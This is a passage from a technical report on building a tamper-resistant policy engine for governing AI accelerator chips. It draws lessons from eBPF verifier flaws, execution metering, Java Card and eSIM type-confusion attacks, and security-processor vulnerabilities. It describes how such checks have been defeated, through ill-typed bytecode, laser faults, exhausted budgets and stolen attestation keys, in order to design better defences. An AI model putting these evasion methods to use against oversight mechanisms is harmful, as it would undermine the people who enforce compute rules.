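From January 2016, any user of a Linux machine could load certain simple eBPF programs unless the administrator disabled this. In October 2021, the kernel's developers reversed the default, so only privileged users can load programs unless the administrator decides otherwise. Several Linux distributors had already made the same change.

The developers gave speculative execution as their reason. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and run them early. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work still affects the timing of later memory accesses. On vulnerable processors, a program can use this timing to learn secrets without ever officially making a forbidden access, and a checker that analyzes only the program's official behavior may miss the leak. The long series of checker flaws gave administrators another reason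 not to accept programs from untrusted authors.

Errors in the checker could still do harm after Linux restricted who may load programs. Linux's CAP_BPF permission lets software load eBPF programs without controlling the whole machine, and many systems that run customers' applications in isolated containers use it. The four-year-old error that Sun and Su found let anyone with this permission gain full administrator control of the machine. A hostile signatory to an AI chip's policies would be in a similar position.

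Developers also tend to relax the checks once they trust a program's author. According to *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026), Linux deliberately lets some privileged programs read stack memory they have never filled. One tool that logs the commands users type sent out an 84-byte record for each command. When the command was short, the rest of the record contained leftover data, including kernel addresses that Linux randomizes to hinder attackers. A policy that reports to an auditor could likewise leak fragments of the owner's secrets. If engineers built a policy engine from Linux's code and treated every signed policy as privileged, they would inherit the relaxed checks. They could prevent this leak by having the engine set the stack to zero before each run.

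Dasu and colleagues found nine such bugs in real programs that the checker had accepted, so acceptance is weak evidence that a program does what it was meant to do. One program returned 2, which means "let the packet pass" when a packet arrives but meant "drop it" at the point where the program was running.

### Helper functions or control flow

Two thirds of all the repaired defects were in the runtime, but the runtime contains much besides helpers, so that share doesn't show whether designers of a policy language should worry more about each new helper function than about loops and branches. Chen and colleagues also examined 642 defects one by one, and the causes they found are better evidence. The table below combines some of their categories, and its last column is a judgment about a small policy engine.

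| Cause | Defects | Would a policy engine share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helper code, or the checker's model of what a helper does | 72 (11%) | Yes, with every helper |
| Older kernel code that eBPF made reachable | 100 (16%) | Yes, if helpers call existing firmware |
| Timing between simultaneous tasks, or the lifetime of shared objects | 215 (33%) | Only if programs overlap or share objects |
| Maps and other runtime code | 47 (7%) | Partly |
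| Checker's reasoning about values, types and paths, and its other code | 100 (16%) | Yes, unless the language is simpler |
| Compiler | 54 (8%) | No, with an interpreter |
| Tools outside the kernel, or mismatches between parts | 54 (8%) | Partly |

Helpers account directly for 72 defects, while errors in merging and skipping paths, the category closest to control flow, account for 21. This difference supports the suspicion about helpers, but less strongly than the totals alone would. Linux has more than 200 helper functions and only a few ways to branch or loop, so one helper has probably caused fewer defects on average than one control-flow feature. The sample also omits rare classes of weakness, including excessive looping and uncontrolled recursion, which together had 67 cases in the full collection.

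The code and data a helper touches seem to matter more than the number of helpers. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, an eBPF program called a helper to shorten a network packet. The helper used older memory-releasing code that had never had to handle the new kind of buffer holding the packet, and the kernel crashed. In another case, a program changed a shared table while the processor was handling an interrupt. The table's lock didn't allow for that, so two processors could each wait forever for the other.

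A helper that copies a finished measurement, such as the license's age, into a register does neither of these things. A helper that lets a policy program change a chip's network settings might do both. The policy language could therefore include many helpers for reading data and very few for taking action. A program could return "allow" or "stop", and fixed firmware would carry out the decision.

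A third of the defects in Chen and colleagues' sample depended on overlapping tasks or shared objects, which also gives some support to running one policy program at a time. This would not remove all of these defects, because one of them arose in a single task, when the kernel ran out of memory while detaching a program and put back a reference to an object it was about to delete.

### A smaller checker for policies

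The earlier estimate of a 63% chance that a 20,000-line bytecode engine has at least one exploitable defect assumed 0.05 such defects per thousand lines, which looks optimistic given this record. At least five of the checker flaws described here could give a program's author control of kernel memory: the missing argument check, the forgotten address type, the wrongly skipped path and Sun and Su's two. Five in 22,000 lines is about 0.23 per thousand, which raises the chance to 99%. This rate may overstate the risk, because Linux rarely had all five flaws at once and its checker kept changing, which a policy checker need not do. But five is only a minimum, and few policy engines would get as much scrutiny as Linux.

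Much of the checker exists because eBPF has to be fast. A program that handles millions of packets per second would be too slow if it tested every memory access while it ran, so Linux proves the accesses safe beforehand. A policy program might run once a minute. Suppose it loops through a log of 100,000 entries with 10 instructions for each, and the interpreter needs 50 clock cycles per instruction. On a control processor running at 1 billion cycles per second, the program takes 0.05 seconds. Testing every access against the edge of the buffer might add 5 cycles per instruction, or 0.005 seconds in total. The tests would add a few dozen lines to the interpreter and let the chip do without range tracking, which depends on thousands of lines.

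Run-time tests find a mistake only when it happens. If an approved policy contained a bad read that occurred on the first day of each year, every chip that failed closed would stop that day. Signatories should therefore still run a full checker on their own computers before they sign. An error in that checker could let through a policy that stops chips, but it could not let the policy read or write memory outside its own area, because the chip tests each access. Huang and colleagues estimate that only 1.62% to 3.74% of memory accesses in public eBPF programs can't be proven safe, so the checker would probably leave few doubtful cases for people to examine.

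Requiring signatures would rule out programs from anonymous authors, a threat that Linux faced before 2021. Signatures do less to protect against a hostile signatory, but a quorum would add protection that Linux lacks. On a Linux machine, one user with the right permission can load a program that nobody else has seen. Under a five-of-seven rule, a hostile signatory would have to get the same program past four others, each of whom could run a different checker on it. If they all used the same checker, they could all miss the same error, such as the four-year-old one that Sun and Su found.

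## Guaranteeing that a policy finishes in bounded time

A policy program that stays within its own memory can still loop forever. The engine would then never get an answer, and the workload would either stall or keep running with no rule applied. Designers can prevent this by leaving loops out of the language, calculating a maximum running time in advance, or stopping any program that exceeds a set limit.

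### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Given any supposed test for this, a programmer could write a program that runs the test on itself, then loops forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it will loop. The test would be wrong about that program. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem, now called Rice's theorem, that extends the result to nearly every question about a program's behavior. For example, no test can decide for every policy program whether it would ever allow a cluster of more than 1,024 chips.

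Both results apply to Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation given enough memory, and they rule out only a test that gives the right answer for every program. An engineer can still prove that a particular program stops, for example because its only loop counts down from 1,024. A checker can reject every program it cannot decide about, as Linux's does, though this also rejects some good ones. Designers can also restrict a language so that all of its programs stop.

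A policy engine only needs to determine whether a program finishes within a fixed limit, say a million instructions, not whether it ever finishes. For a given input, it can do this by running the program up to the limit. Predicting the result for all inputs is harder. Eight 8-byte measurements have 2^512 possible combinations, so a checker has to analyze ranges of values instead of trying every combination.

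### Languages without loops

Classic BPF, the packet filter from the early 1990s that eBPF extends, lets a program jump forward but never back. Each instruction runs at most once, so a program at Linux's limit of 4,096 instructions takes at most 4,096 steps. Bitcoin Script, in which users state the conditions for spending their coins, has no backward jumps either. Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may use which data, has conditions and set operations but no loops. The lack of loops helped its developers prove properties of its evaluator.

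This guarantee needs almost no trusted code, since the engine only has to check that every jump goes forward. But as with the loop-free rules described earlier, a program can't loop over a log to count its entries. An author could write out the steps for every entry, but at 10 instructions of 8 bytes each, 100,000 entries would make an 8-megabyte policy, and classic BPF's limit on program length would cover only about 400 entries. Designers would more likely add a helper function that does the counting. The loop then moves into the firmware, and the program's length no longer limits its running time.

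Bitcoin ran into this problem in July 2015, when a miner published a transaction of almost one megabyte that combined thousands of small payments. Each payment needed a signature check, and each check processed much of the transaction again, so doubling the transaction's size roughly quadrupled the work. One developer found that it took about 25 seconds to verify. Bitcoin's developers introduced a new transaction format in 2017 in which the work grows only in proportion to size, but the old format is still valid.

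### Bounds computed before running

Linux accepts eBPF programs of up to a million instructions from privileged users and 4,096 from others, according to *SafeBPF* (2024). The checker also examines at most a million instructions, counting every path and every iteration of a loop. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), it follows a loop with a known bound one iteration at a time until the loop ends or the checker reaches its instruction limit.

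The earlier policy that counts chips in a log of up to 100,000 entries would probably fail this test. At 10 instructions per round, the loop alone uses the full million, and the few instructions around it push the total over the limit, unless the checker can treat some rounds as equivalent. Dead code can also use up the allowance. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested a program with a three-instruction loop on a path that no input could reach. With 350,000 rounds, the older checker needed 1,050,013 instructions and rejected the program, while their improved version recognized the dead path after 10 instructions.

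Developers have to work around such rejections. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 changes to safe programs that the checker had refused. In 27 of them, developers had split or simplified a program that exceeded a limit. A separate caching tool needed two programs and ended up with seven. If a policy had to be broken up this way, signatories would have to review the pieces and how they pass data to one another.

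The limit also fails to keep running times short, because it doesn't count the work inside helper functions. One Linux helper repeats a piece of a program up to about 8.4 million times per call. At a nanosecond per repetition, two nested levels take 20 hours and three take about 19,000 years. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, wrote a program with nested calls to this helper, and the checker accepted it. They ran it for 800 seconds and calculated that a longer version could run for millions of years. When Linux gained the helper, the news site LWN had written that limits on instructions and stack depth would prevent nested loops from running nearly forever.

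Simplicity, a language for blockchain contracts, makes the bound easier to compute. It has no loops or recursion, but a program can reuse its own parts. If each of 40 lines runs the previous line twice, the program takes about 2^40 steps, or a trillion. A checker can calculate this without running the program, because doing A and then B takes the sum of their steps, and choosing between them takes at most the larger number. It visits each line once, so it can reject the program after 40 additions. A policy language could treat loops similarly by requiring authors to write "repeat at most 100,000 times". The checker would then multiply the steps in one round by 100,000, and it would count all 100,000 rounds even for an owner whose log has only 500 entries.

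The checker needs its own time limit. A kernel patch by Dwivedi describes programs that pass Linux's checks quickly but then occupy the kernel for a long time, because a later stage removes unneeded instructions one by one and moves all the rest each time. The patch lets an administrator interrupt this work but does not reduce it. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) limit the running time of a related component, which checks mathematical proofs that a program's author supplies to show that the program is safe. Their code sets time and memory counters in proportion to the size of the input and reduces them before every loop whose length depends on the input. They proved that it always finishes in time proportional to the input's size. The roughly 5,000-line checker that theirs replaces had 13 bugs, some of which could have made the kernel accept unsafe programs.

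### Budgets that run out

An interpreter can also let any program start and count what it uses:

```
budget = 1,000,000
repeat:
    fetch the next instruction and look up its price
    if the price exceeds the budget: abandon the program
    subtract the price from the budget
    carry out the instruction
```

Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers all run the same contract programs, uses such a budget, called gas. A user sets a gas limit for each transaction, and if the program exhausts it, the network reverses the program's changes but the user still pays the fee. Some runtimes for WebAssembly, a bytecode format that began in web browsers, offer a similar budget called fuel.

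Metering limits running time effectively only if it charges each operation roughly in proportion to the work it does. In September 2016 an attacker filled Ethereum's blocks with calls to an instruction that looked up the size of another contract. The lookup often required a disk read but cost only 20 gas, compared with 3 for a simple addition, so the attacker could slow the whole network cheaply. In October developers raised the price to 700, which required every operator to upgrade. Another underpriced operation let an attacker create millions of empty accounts that every full node had to store, and a second upgrade followed in November. A policy engine's meter would go wrong in the same way if it counted a helper that merges a 30-megabyte log as the same amount of work as one that reads a clock.

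Measuring time directly avoids the need to assign each operation a weight in advance. Linux used to cap one kind of loop at 8,388,608 rounds, a figure eBPF developer Alexei Starovoitov called "a random number", according to LWN. *Add verifier support for timed may_goto* (Dwivedi, 2025) replaced this cap with a limit of 250 milliseconds. The new code reads the clock only once every 65,535 rounds, so a loop that takes 10 microseconds per round could run for another 0.66 seconds between readings. The patch also doesn't limit the running time of the whole program.

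If a policy has a time limit, the owner of an AI chip may be able to make it miss its deadline by using control of the chip's power and temperature to slow the processor. A limit on the number of instructions gives the same result on every chip, and signatories can reproduce that result on their own computers before they sign. The engine could use the instruction limit as its main limit and keep a hardware timer for failures inside helpers.

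Stopping a program partway is awkward in Linux because the program may hold a lock that other parts of the kernel are waiting for, according to LWN. *PeeR* (Carin, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) pauses long programs only when they call a helper, since the checker has already verified that those points are safe. The system needed about 5,000 lines of code. One of the programs studied can run a loop of roughly 100 instructions up to 2,000 times without calling a helper. Sahu and Chintamaneni propose another way to end runaway programs, but their termination code needs at least one free processor core. A small guarantee processor might have only one core, which the runaway program would be using. An interpreter that counts every instruction doesn't need a second core, and it can stop policy programs at any point if they hold no locks and only return a verdict.

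| Method | Rules it excludes | Trusted code it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No backward jumps | Counts and sums over lists of unknown length, unless a helper does them | One comparison per jump, plus any helper that loops |
| Bound computed in advance | Programs over the limit, and safe programs whose bound the checker can't find | Thousands of lines in Linux; perhaps a few hundred if each loop states its limit |
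| Budget while running | None in advance, but any program may run out | A few dozen lines in the interpreter, a price list and a timer |

The line counts for a policy engine are rough guesses. As with the memory checks, signatories could compute a static bound on a policy's running time on their own computers. The chip would then only need to enforce the budget, as a safeguard against mistakes.

### Two milliseconds per check

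Suppose a guarantee processor runs at 500 MHz and executes one instruction per cycle. A policy that executes a million instructions takes 2 milliseconds. If the engine evaluates the policy for each workload kernel (a small program that the accelerator runs, such as a matrix multiplication), then at 10 kernels per second the policy uses 20 milliseconds of every second, or 2% of the processor's time.

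This estimate assumes the policy runs as machine code. An interpreter that needs 50 cycles per bytecode instruction, the figure used earlier, would take 100 milliseconds per check, so ten checks per second would use all of the processor's time. A compiler would bring the load back to 2% but would add trusted code. Accelerators can start thousands of kernels per second. At 1,000 per second, a 2% budget allows 20 microseconds per check, enough for 10,000 machine instructions or 200 interpreted ones. A loop-free rule with a few comparisons fits easily. The engine could evaluate a longer policy only when the log or the cluster changes and reuse the answer in between.

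If the accelerator waits for each answer, the 10 checks also take up 2% of its working time. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate overheads of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. If the check runs alongside the workload, the accelerator loses no time, but a forbidden kernel could run for 2 milliseconds before the chip stops it. That delay hardly matters for a rule about training runs that last for months.

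Memory needs its own limit because a program can use a lot of it in very few steps. In a language that can join strings, a program can turn a one-byte string into a gigabyte by doubling it 30 times. Ethereum charges for memory at a rate that rises with the amount, so one megabyte costs about 2.2 million gas and two megabytes about 8.6 million. A policy engine can more simply give each program a fixed block of memory that cannot grow. A program that needs to remember every chip it has counted would then have to fit its list into that block.

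### One slow chip

In synchronized training, the chips exchange results after each step, and none can continue until all have finished. If one chip in a cluster of 10,000 stalls for one second, the cluster loses 10,000 chip-seconds, or nearly three hours of one chip's work.

Delays that are rare on any one chip therefore become common across a large cluster. Suppose that on each step a chip has a 1-in-100,000 chance that its policy check takes 100 milliseconds longer than usual. At least one chip is then late on about 10% of steps in a cluster of 10,000 chips, and on about 63% in a cluster of 100,000. If steps last one second, training slows by about 1% in the smaller cluster and 6% in the larger.

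Running times can vary widely in practice. Carin and colleagues measured one eBPF data store whose median run took 0.5 microseconds, while the slowest 1% took at least 248 microseconds. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes giving operators an estimated range of running times before they install a program, because contention for shared resources can also slow it down. The upper end of that range matters most for a chip in synchronized training. The engine could give every check the same time slot, even if most finish early, so that all chips lose the same small amount of time at the same moment.

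### When the budget runs out

A program that uses up its execution budget hasn't determined whether the workload complies with the rule. If the chip then blocks the workload (fails closed), one badly written policy can again idle a whole fleet, and an attacker who can lengthen an input can halt someone else's work. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips costs $20,000 per hour, not counting the delay to the model.

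If a chip fails open, allowing the workload when its policy runs out of budget, the owner has a reason to exhaust that budget. Each restart gives a chip a new identifier in the operation log, so 1,000 chips that each restart 100 times during a run can fill 100,000 entries. If the policy runs out of budget on such a log, the owner escapes the cap by restarting machines, without breaking any code.

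The chip could instead keep its last answer for a limited time while the authority investigates. During a grace period of one day in every 90-day license, 100,000 H100s at top speed could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The grace period would have to be shorter for larger clusters. The chip would also have to record in secure memory that it had used the grace period, or the owner could restart the chip to get another.

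A stricter fallback rule is probably better. When the program reaches its limit, the chip could apply a short loop-free rule that always finishes, such as allowing the workload only if the cluster has at most 1,024 chips. Honest owners of small clusters could then keep working under a bad policy, and an owner with a large cluster would gain nothing by padding the log. Registered large runs would still stop, unless the fallback also accepted an emergency license from the authority. The minimal baseline ruleset that Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 to protect owners from harsh policies would be unsuitable here, because an owner could switch to it at will.

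The engine also needs a rule for handling anything the unfinished program has written. Ethereum reverses all of it, which keeps records consistent. But if a policy program keeps the running total of an owner's computing, reversing its changes removes the latest work from the total, and the owner could make the program hit its execution limit on purpose to keep the total low. The firmware should therefore update such totals itself before the policy program starts.

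## Virtual machines on smart cards and secure elements

Linux checks eBPF programs for whoever runs the computer, who normally wants the checks to work. The owner of an AI chip may want them to fail, and can physically tamper with the chip. Smart cards, the small chips in bank cards and SIMs, have long faced the same threat, since the person holding one may be a thief. Their makers harden them against tampering, and their issuers can often add programs after manufacture. Engineers call such a chip a secure element, especially when it is inside a phone or a car.

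### Java Card and its firewall

Many of these chips run Java Card, a reduced version of the Java programming language with its own virtual machine. Oracle, which owns the technology, put the number of new devices at "close to six billion" a year, according to Security Explorations' *Java Card* (2019). A developer compiles a small program, called an applet, into bytecode, and whoever holds the card's loading keys installs it. On early cards, the manufacturer had to load every function at the factory, according to *Towards Low-level Cryptographic Primitives for JavaCards* (2018).

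Applets from different companies can share a card, so Java Card puts a firewall between them. The card records which applet owns each object (a bundle of data in memory). When an applet tries to use an object, the firewall checks whether that applet owns it. The card's own system code can access everything.

The firewall works only if applets can't forge references, the values that locate objects. Java's rules let a program copy a reference but not calculate one. The bytecode verifier enforces these rules by checking, before an applet runs, that no instruction uses a number as a reference or one type of object as another.

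Desktop Java runs the verifier when it loads a program. Welte (2025) writes in *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard* that card processors often have only tens of kilobytes of working memory, and that engineers generally assume the verifier needs more. Issuers therefore usually run it on their own computers, and the card checks only that the applet came from someone with the right keys. *An Efficient and Simple Way to Test the Security of Java Cards* (2005) predicted that the next generation of cards would carry their own verifiers, but few makers added them.

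### Type confusion on eight cards

If a flaw lets an applet treat its list of ten one-byte numbers as ten two-byte numbers, the card still allows it to read ten elements, but those now cover 20 bytes, and the last ten bytes may belong to another applet. Researchers call this type confusion. It is more dangerous when the virtual machine accepts an ordinary number as a reference, because the applet can then choose which part of memory to use.

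Mostowski and Poll (2008), in *Malicious Code on Java Card Smartcards*, tried to cause type confusion on eight cards from four manufacturers. Unlike a typical thief, they had the keys needed to load their own applets. On seven of the cards, they ran, or at least loaded, ill-typed code, meaning code that breaks the type rules. The table groups the cards by the defense the researchers found or inferred.

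| Main defense | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type checks while running | 2 | No attack worked |
| Array limits measured in bytes, with some type checks | 1 | Some confusion, no harm |
| Size checks on every object | 2 | An applet could change the identifiers of other applets |
| Verifier on the card | 2 | One card resisted; on the other, an applet could reach other applets' memory |
| None of these | 1 | An applet could reach other applets' data |

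The broken card with a verifier had a bug in a feature that undoes a group of changes. After undoing the creation of an object, the card kept one reference to it and then reused its memory for an object of another type. The applet contained no illegal instruction, so the verifier did not reject it. Both cards with full run-time type checks had the same bug, but they stopped when an applet tried to exploit the resulting type confusion.

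Mostowski and Poll concluded that run-time type checks are probably more robust than a verifier. *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the use of run-time checks with a proof that, in a small model language, they can leave attackers who ignore the type rules with no more power than attackers who obey them. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the result.

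Code that passes the verifier has broken other cards too. *Java Card security, Software and Combined attacks* (Dubreuil, 2016) describes several cases from Dubreuil's work at Serma, a company that evaluates card security. On some cards, a legal applet could overflow its working memory by two bytes. The extra bytes changed the card's record of which applet was running, so the firewall let the applet read every applet's data.

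Other cards misread backward jumps. The verifier correctly read a jump of −100 bytes, but the card read the same 16 bits as +65,436 and jumped to code that the verifier had never examined in that context. As with the parsers described earlier, two programs interpreted the same bytes differently, and signing those bytes would not have prevented the error.

### Oracle's answer in 2019

In March 2019 the research lab Security Explorations announced 18 flaws in the Java Card reference implementation, which Oracle publishes as a simulator. Several arose because the virtual machine used a value from the bytecode without checking it (Security Explorations, 2019). The flaws could expose all of a card's memory and bypass the firewall between applets. A separate flaw in Gemalto SIM cards let an attacker load an applet by text message.

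Oracle replied that it had not intended the reference implementation for production use and that other companies had to assess their own products. To the argument that Oracle's verifier would detect the malicious applets, Security Explorations answered that an attacker could skip the verifier because it runs outside the card. An attacker would normally also need keys to load an applet, but the Gemalto flaw removed that requirement. SecurityWeek reported that neither Oracle nor Gemalto appeared to take the findings very seriously.

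### The Kigen eSIM

An eSIM is a chip that can hold several mobile subscriptions, called profiles, and download new ones. Each profile can bring its own applets and loading keys. In 2025 Gowdiak's lab broke the security of an eSIM chip running Kigen's software. The chip carried a test profile whose loading keys the mobile industry had published in a specification, so the researchers could install an applet that no verifier had approved. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* traces the failure to confusion between objects and arrays, a weakness related to the 2019 findings.

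The applet gave the researchers the private key that proved the chip's identity. With it they could imitate the chip in software and download unencrypted profiles they had bought from operators including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. The profiles contained the secret keys that identify a subscriber to the network. In a test with Orange Poland, the researchers put a copy of one subscriber's profile in a second phone. That phone began to receive the subscriber's calls and messages, and the first phone no longer received them. The download servers did not react when one chip identity fetched so many profiles.

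A stolen attestation key could cause a similar problem for AI chips. A program could use it to report that a genuine chip was running approved firmware while the chip did something else. The authority would need to look for identities that appeared in two places or reported more work than one chip could do.

Kigen had already added type checks to almost all of its virtual machine's roughly 180 instructions. But these checks tracked the type of only the top item on the stack and included a universal type that could stand for either a number or an object. The researchers reported more than 100 places where the checks failed. An eSIM from another maker, Giesecke+Devrient, also allowed illegal conversions between types, but it stored array sizes separately from object data, so the attack on Kigen's chip did not work on it directly.

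Kigen paid the lab $30,000 and sent a patch to its customers. Kigen's *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) attributes the problem to the test profile and says that an attacker needs physical access and publicly known keys. Kigen concedes in the bulletin that "there is currently no reliable method to enforce bytecode verification", so the patch blocks applets in test profiles. Kigen also told The Hacker News that the problem affected one variant meant for development. Security Explorations disputes this because it found the same underlying flaws in another company's card with a different version of Kigen's software. Its evidence on that point is stronger than Kigen's, because the virtual machine's errors do not depend on how an applet arrives. However, it only simulated an attack by text message, and that attack would also have required the loading keys.

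### What the certificate covered

The compromised chip belonged to a certified product line. Common Criteria, an international security evaluation scheme, uses assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, requires eSIMs to have at least EAL4 with extra tests, and the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, advertised a higher level for the hardware. Java Cards on sale range from EAL5+ to EAL6+, according to *Innovative Countermeasures to Defeat Cyber Attacks Against Blockchain Wallets* (2023).

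A higher evaluation level means that evaluators examined the properties in scope more thoroughly. When Gowdiak asked how the chip had passed, GSMA's staff replied that the flaws "were not within the scope of the initial programme", according to Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme*. None of GSMA's specifications for remote eSIM management required bytecode verification. The staff added that some manufacturers' own protections might stop the attack, and that GSMA was reconsidering the scope.

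Within weeks, GSMA published guidance, *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025), which recommends that every applet pass verification and that nobody alter it afterwards. Kigen expected GSMA's next specifications to make verification mandatory. In September Kigen (2026) announced new certificates under the same scheme for its automotive chips. Buyers would still need to know whether evaluators had attacked the virtual machine with ill-typed code. An authority that accepts a certificate for a policy engine should ask the same question.

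### Faults in code that passed the check

A combined attack pairs a legal applet with a physical disturbance. After the verifier approves the applet, a laser pulse aimed at the running chip makes the processor execute something other than what the verifier examined. Dubreuil cites attacks in which the fault disrupted the instruction that checks an object's type. Moving the verifier onto the card does not prevent this. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack on a card whose own verifier had approved the applet.

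Laser faults are partly random, so the attacker usually designs an applet in which a small disturbance is useful. An AI chip's owner could not do this without a signatory's help, because the authorities write the policies. The owner would more likely attack the policy engine itself, for example the final comparison that decides between "allow" and "stop".

Cards can protect against such attacks by marking each value as a number or a reference, repeating important checks, and following the program's path to confirm that it jumps only where it should (control-flow integrity). Marking each 16-bit value with one bit takes about 6% more memory, though information about whole objects takes more. On one card that Mostowski and Poll tested, even the smallest object occupied at least 8 bytes. They noticed no considerable difference in speed between the cards, but they didn't measure the checks separately,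 and faster hardware could have hidden any slowdown.

Slow checks are practical in a policy engine. Running every instruction twice and comparing the results would raise the time to process the earlier 100,000-entry log from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. If the policy ran once a minute, this would use less than 0.2% of the processor's time. A 2-byte checksum for every ten 8-byte instructions would let the engine detect a changed or skipped instruction, and would add 2.5% to the size of the policy.

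Repeating a check helps most when the chip also reacts to failed attacks. Suppose each attempt to disturb one check has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. An owner who tried once a second would defeat a single check in about 17 minutes, but two independent checks in about 12 days. Most successful faults would hit only one of the two checks, and the chip would detect the mismatch. If it erased its keys after ten mismatches, the owner's chance of defeating it would be about 0.5%. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently, and an owner who can predict their timing might disturb both. A faulty power supply could also cause enough mismatches to disable an honest owner's chip.

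The Kigen chip's protections included a firewall, separate stacks, non-executable memory, some control-flow checking and countermeasures against fault injection. None of them stopped the 2025 attack, which needed no fault injection because the virtual machine mishandled types.

### Why the cards have mostly held

Banks and mobile operators have relied on billions of these chips, and large-scale fraud through malicious applets is not a well-known problem. The virtual machines are probably only part of the reason, since applets could do real harm on four of the eight cards in the 2008 tests. Mostowski and Poll noted that issuers of most cards in use had disabled the loading of new applets or restricted it with signatures. When that control failed on the Kigen chip, little else prevented a malicious applet from doing harm.

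Welte argues that checking applets before loading worked because a single bank or operator held the keys to each card and wanted its own card to be safe. On an eSIM, many operators can load code, and each is subject to pressure from its own government. In July 2025, GSMA's list of accredited sites included 44 that could send profiles to eSIMs. If each independently had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its keys, the chance of at least one loss would be 59%. Under the five-of-seven rule, with the same 2% risk for each authority, the chance that at least five lost their keys in one year would be less than 1 in 10 million. Real authorities might share software or a supplier, which would make the true chance higher, but a quorum still restores much of the control lost with eSIMs.

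The low value of a single card has also protected the system. A thief who spends months on a bank card gets access to one account, which the bank can block. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10,000 AI chips do $14.4 million worth of computing in a 30-day month. Security Explorations' initial work on the Kigen chip took about eight months, so a comparable effort could easily pay off for an owner who wanted to keep a large cluster running without a license. The eSIM attack also shows that one card can be worth far more than its contents if it holds a key that many servers trust.

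The public record may make the cards look safer than they are. One supplier refused to sell programmable SIM cards to Security Explorations because its agreements barred it from selling to security companies. The lab also reported that it could obtain some manufacturers' chips only under confidentiality agreements. The lack of published attacks on those chips is therefore weak evidence that they can resist attack.

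### Checking before signing when the owner holds the chip

If the authorities run a verifier on each policy before signing it, and the chip accepts only signed policies, an owner limited to software attacks can't load ill-typed code. Like the off-chip checkers suggested earlier, the verifier can be large, and each authority can use a different one.

The authorities would also have to keep test keys off chips for sale and make sure the signed bytes are exactly the bytes they checked. An applet on an old SIM card could follow the security guidelines of that one card, but an applet in an eSIM profile may end up on almost any certified chip, as TCA (2025), a SIM industry association, points out. A policy for several makers' AI chips would have the same problem, so the authorities should test it on each engine as well as on the verifier.

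Checking a policy before signing it doesn't protect against an engine that handles valid policies wrongly. The owner may be able to steer an approved policy into a rare, untested case by influencing the measurements it reads. The check also doesn't stop an owner from using a laser or a power glitch after the chip has verified the signature. The chip therefore needs its own run-time checks even if every signatory is honest and careful.

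A policy language could avoid much of this problem by having no references. Java Card needs them because applets create and share objects. A policy program could instead keep only numbers in a fixed block of memory and read each measurement by its position in a list, such as 3 for the license's age. The engine would check that the position was within the list. If a fault or a bug changed the 3 to a 4, the program would read the wrong measurement and might give the wrong verdict, but it could not reach the chip's keys.

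## The security processors that would host the policy engine

Most of the designs described so far would run the policy engine on a security processor, a small computer inside a larger chip that starts first, protects the secret keys and decides which other code may run. A policy program that handles only numbers cannot reach the keys, but other firmware on the same processor may be able to. If that firmware has an exploitable flaw, an owner could use it to change the engine's answer without finding any mistake in the engine. PCs, phones and AI accelerators already contain security processors, and researchers have published ways to break them since at least 2009.

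### What a security processor can reach

Intel builds its Management Engine into the chipset that connects a PC's main processor to its other parts. The engine has its own core, memory and operating system, so that malicious software on the main processor can't read its keys or change its code. When the computer starts, the engine checks and loads firmware for several other components.

This isolation does not stop the engine from reaching the rest of the computer. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, a 2017 paper from the security company Positive Technologies, describes how the engine can intercept and alter network packets and the images on a graphics card. The company's researchers counted about 50 internal devices that only the engine can fully control. Petrie and Aarne note that Intel has used the engine for anti-theft features and for licensing processor capabilities, so the engine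 has already enforced rules against people who have the computer in their possession.

Nvidia divides security and management work among several processors. On the H100, the security and management processors mentioned earlier are called the Foundation Security Processor and the GPU System Processor. A third, SEC2, verifies and decrypts incoming data. According to the Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the most privileged code on Nvidia's security microcontrollers can access nearly everything on the chip. A policy engine running at that privilege level could take almost any measurement it needed, but a flaw in neighboring code could expose the engine along with everything else.

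### The published record

Some security processors also imitate a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. The table includes flaws in added functions like this one and in the start-up code. Attacks that don't require physical access usually require administrator rights on the host, which an AI chip's owner has.

| Processor | Year | Component at fault | Physical access needed? | Fix |
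|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine | 2017 | Login check for remote management | No | Firmware update |
| Intel Management Engine | 2017 | Start-up module reading an unsigned settings file | Not always | Firmware update, but some owners could reload the old version |
| Intel Management Engine | 2019 | Read-only start-up code and a memory-access circuit | Not always | Firmware workarounds; corrected circuit in new chips |
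| AMD Platform Security Processor | 2018 | Certificate parser in the TPM imitation | Yes, according to AMD | Firmware update |
| AMD Platform Security Processor | 2021 | Read-only start-up code, under a voltage fault | Yes | None for existing chips |
| AMD main processors | 2025 | Signature check on microcode | No | Update from the computer's maker |
| Apple Secure Enclave | 2020 | Circuit that protects the enclave's memory | Yes | New chips only |
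| Google Titan M | 2022 | Key-management code | No | Firmware update |
| Nvidia control core | 2021 | Gap in the RISC-V instruction standard | Yes, to cause a fault | Unclear |
| Nvidia GPU System Processor | 2025 | Unencrypted control data in its message queues | No | Researchers recommended encryption |
| Nvidia DGX Spark firmware | 2025 | Several, including writes outside intended memory | Not for the worst flaw | Firmware update |

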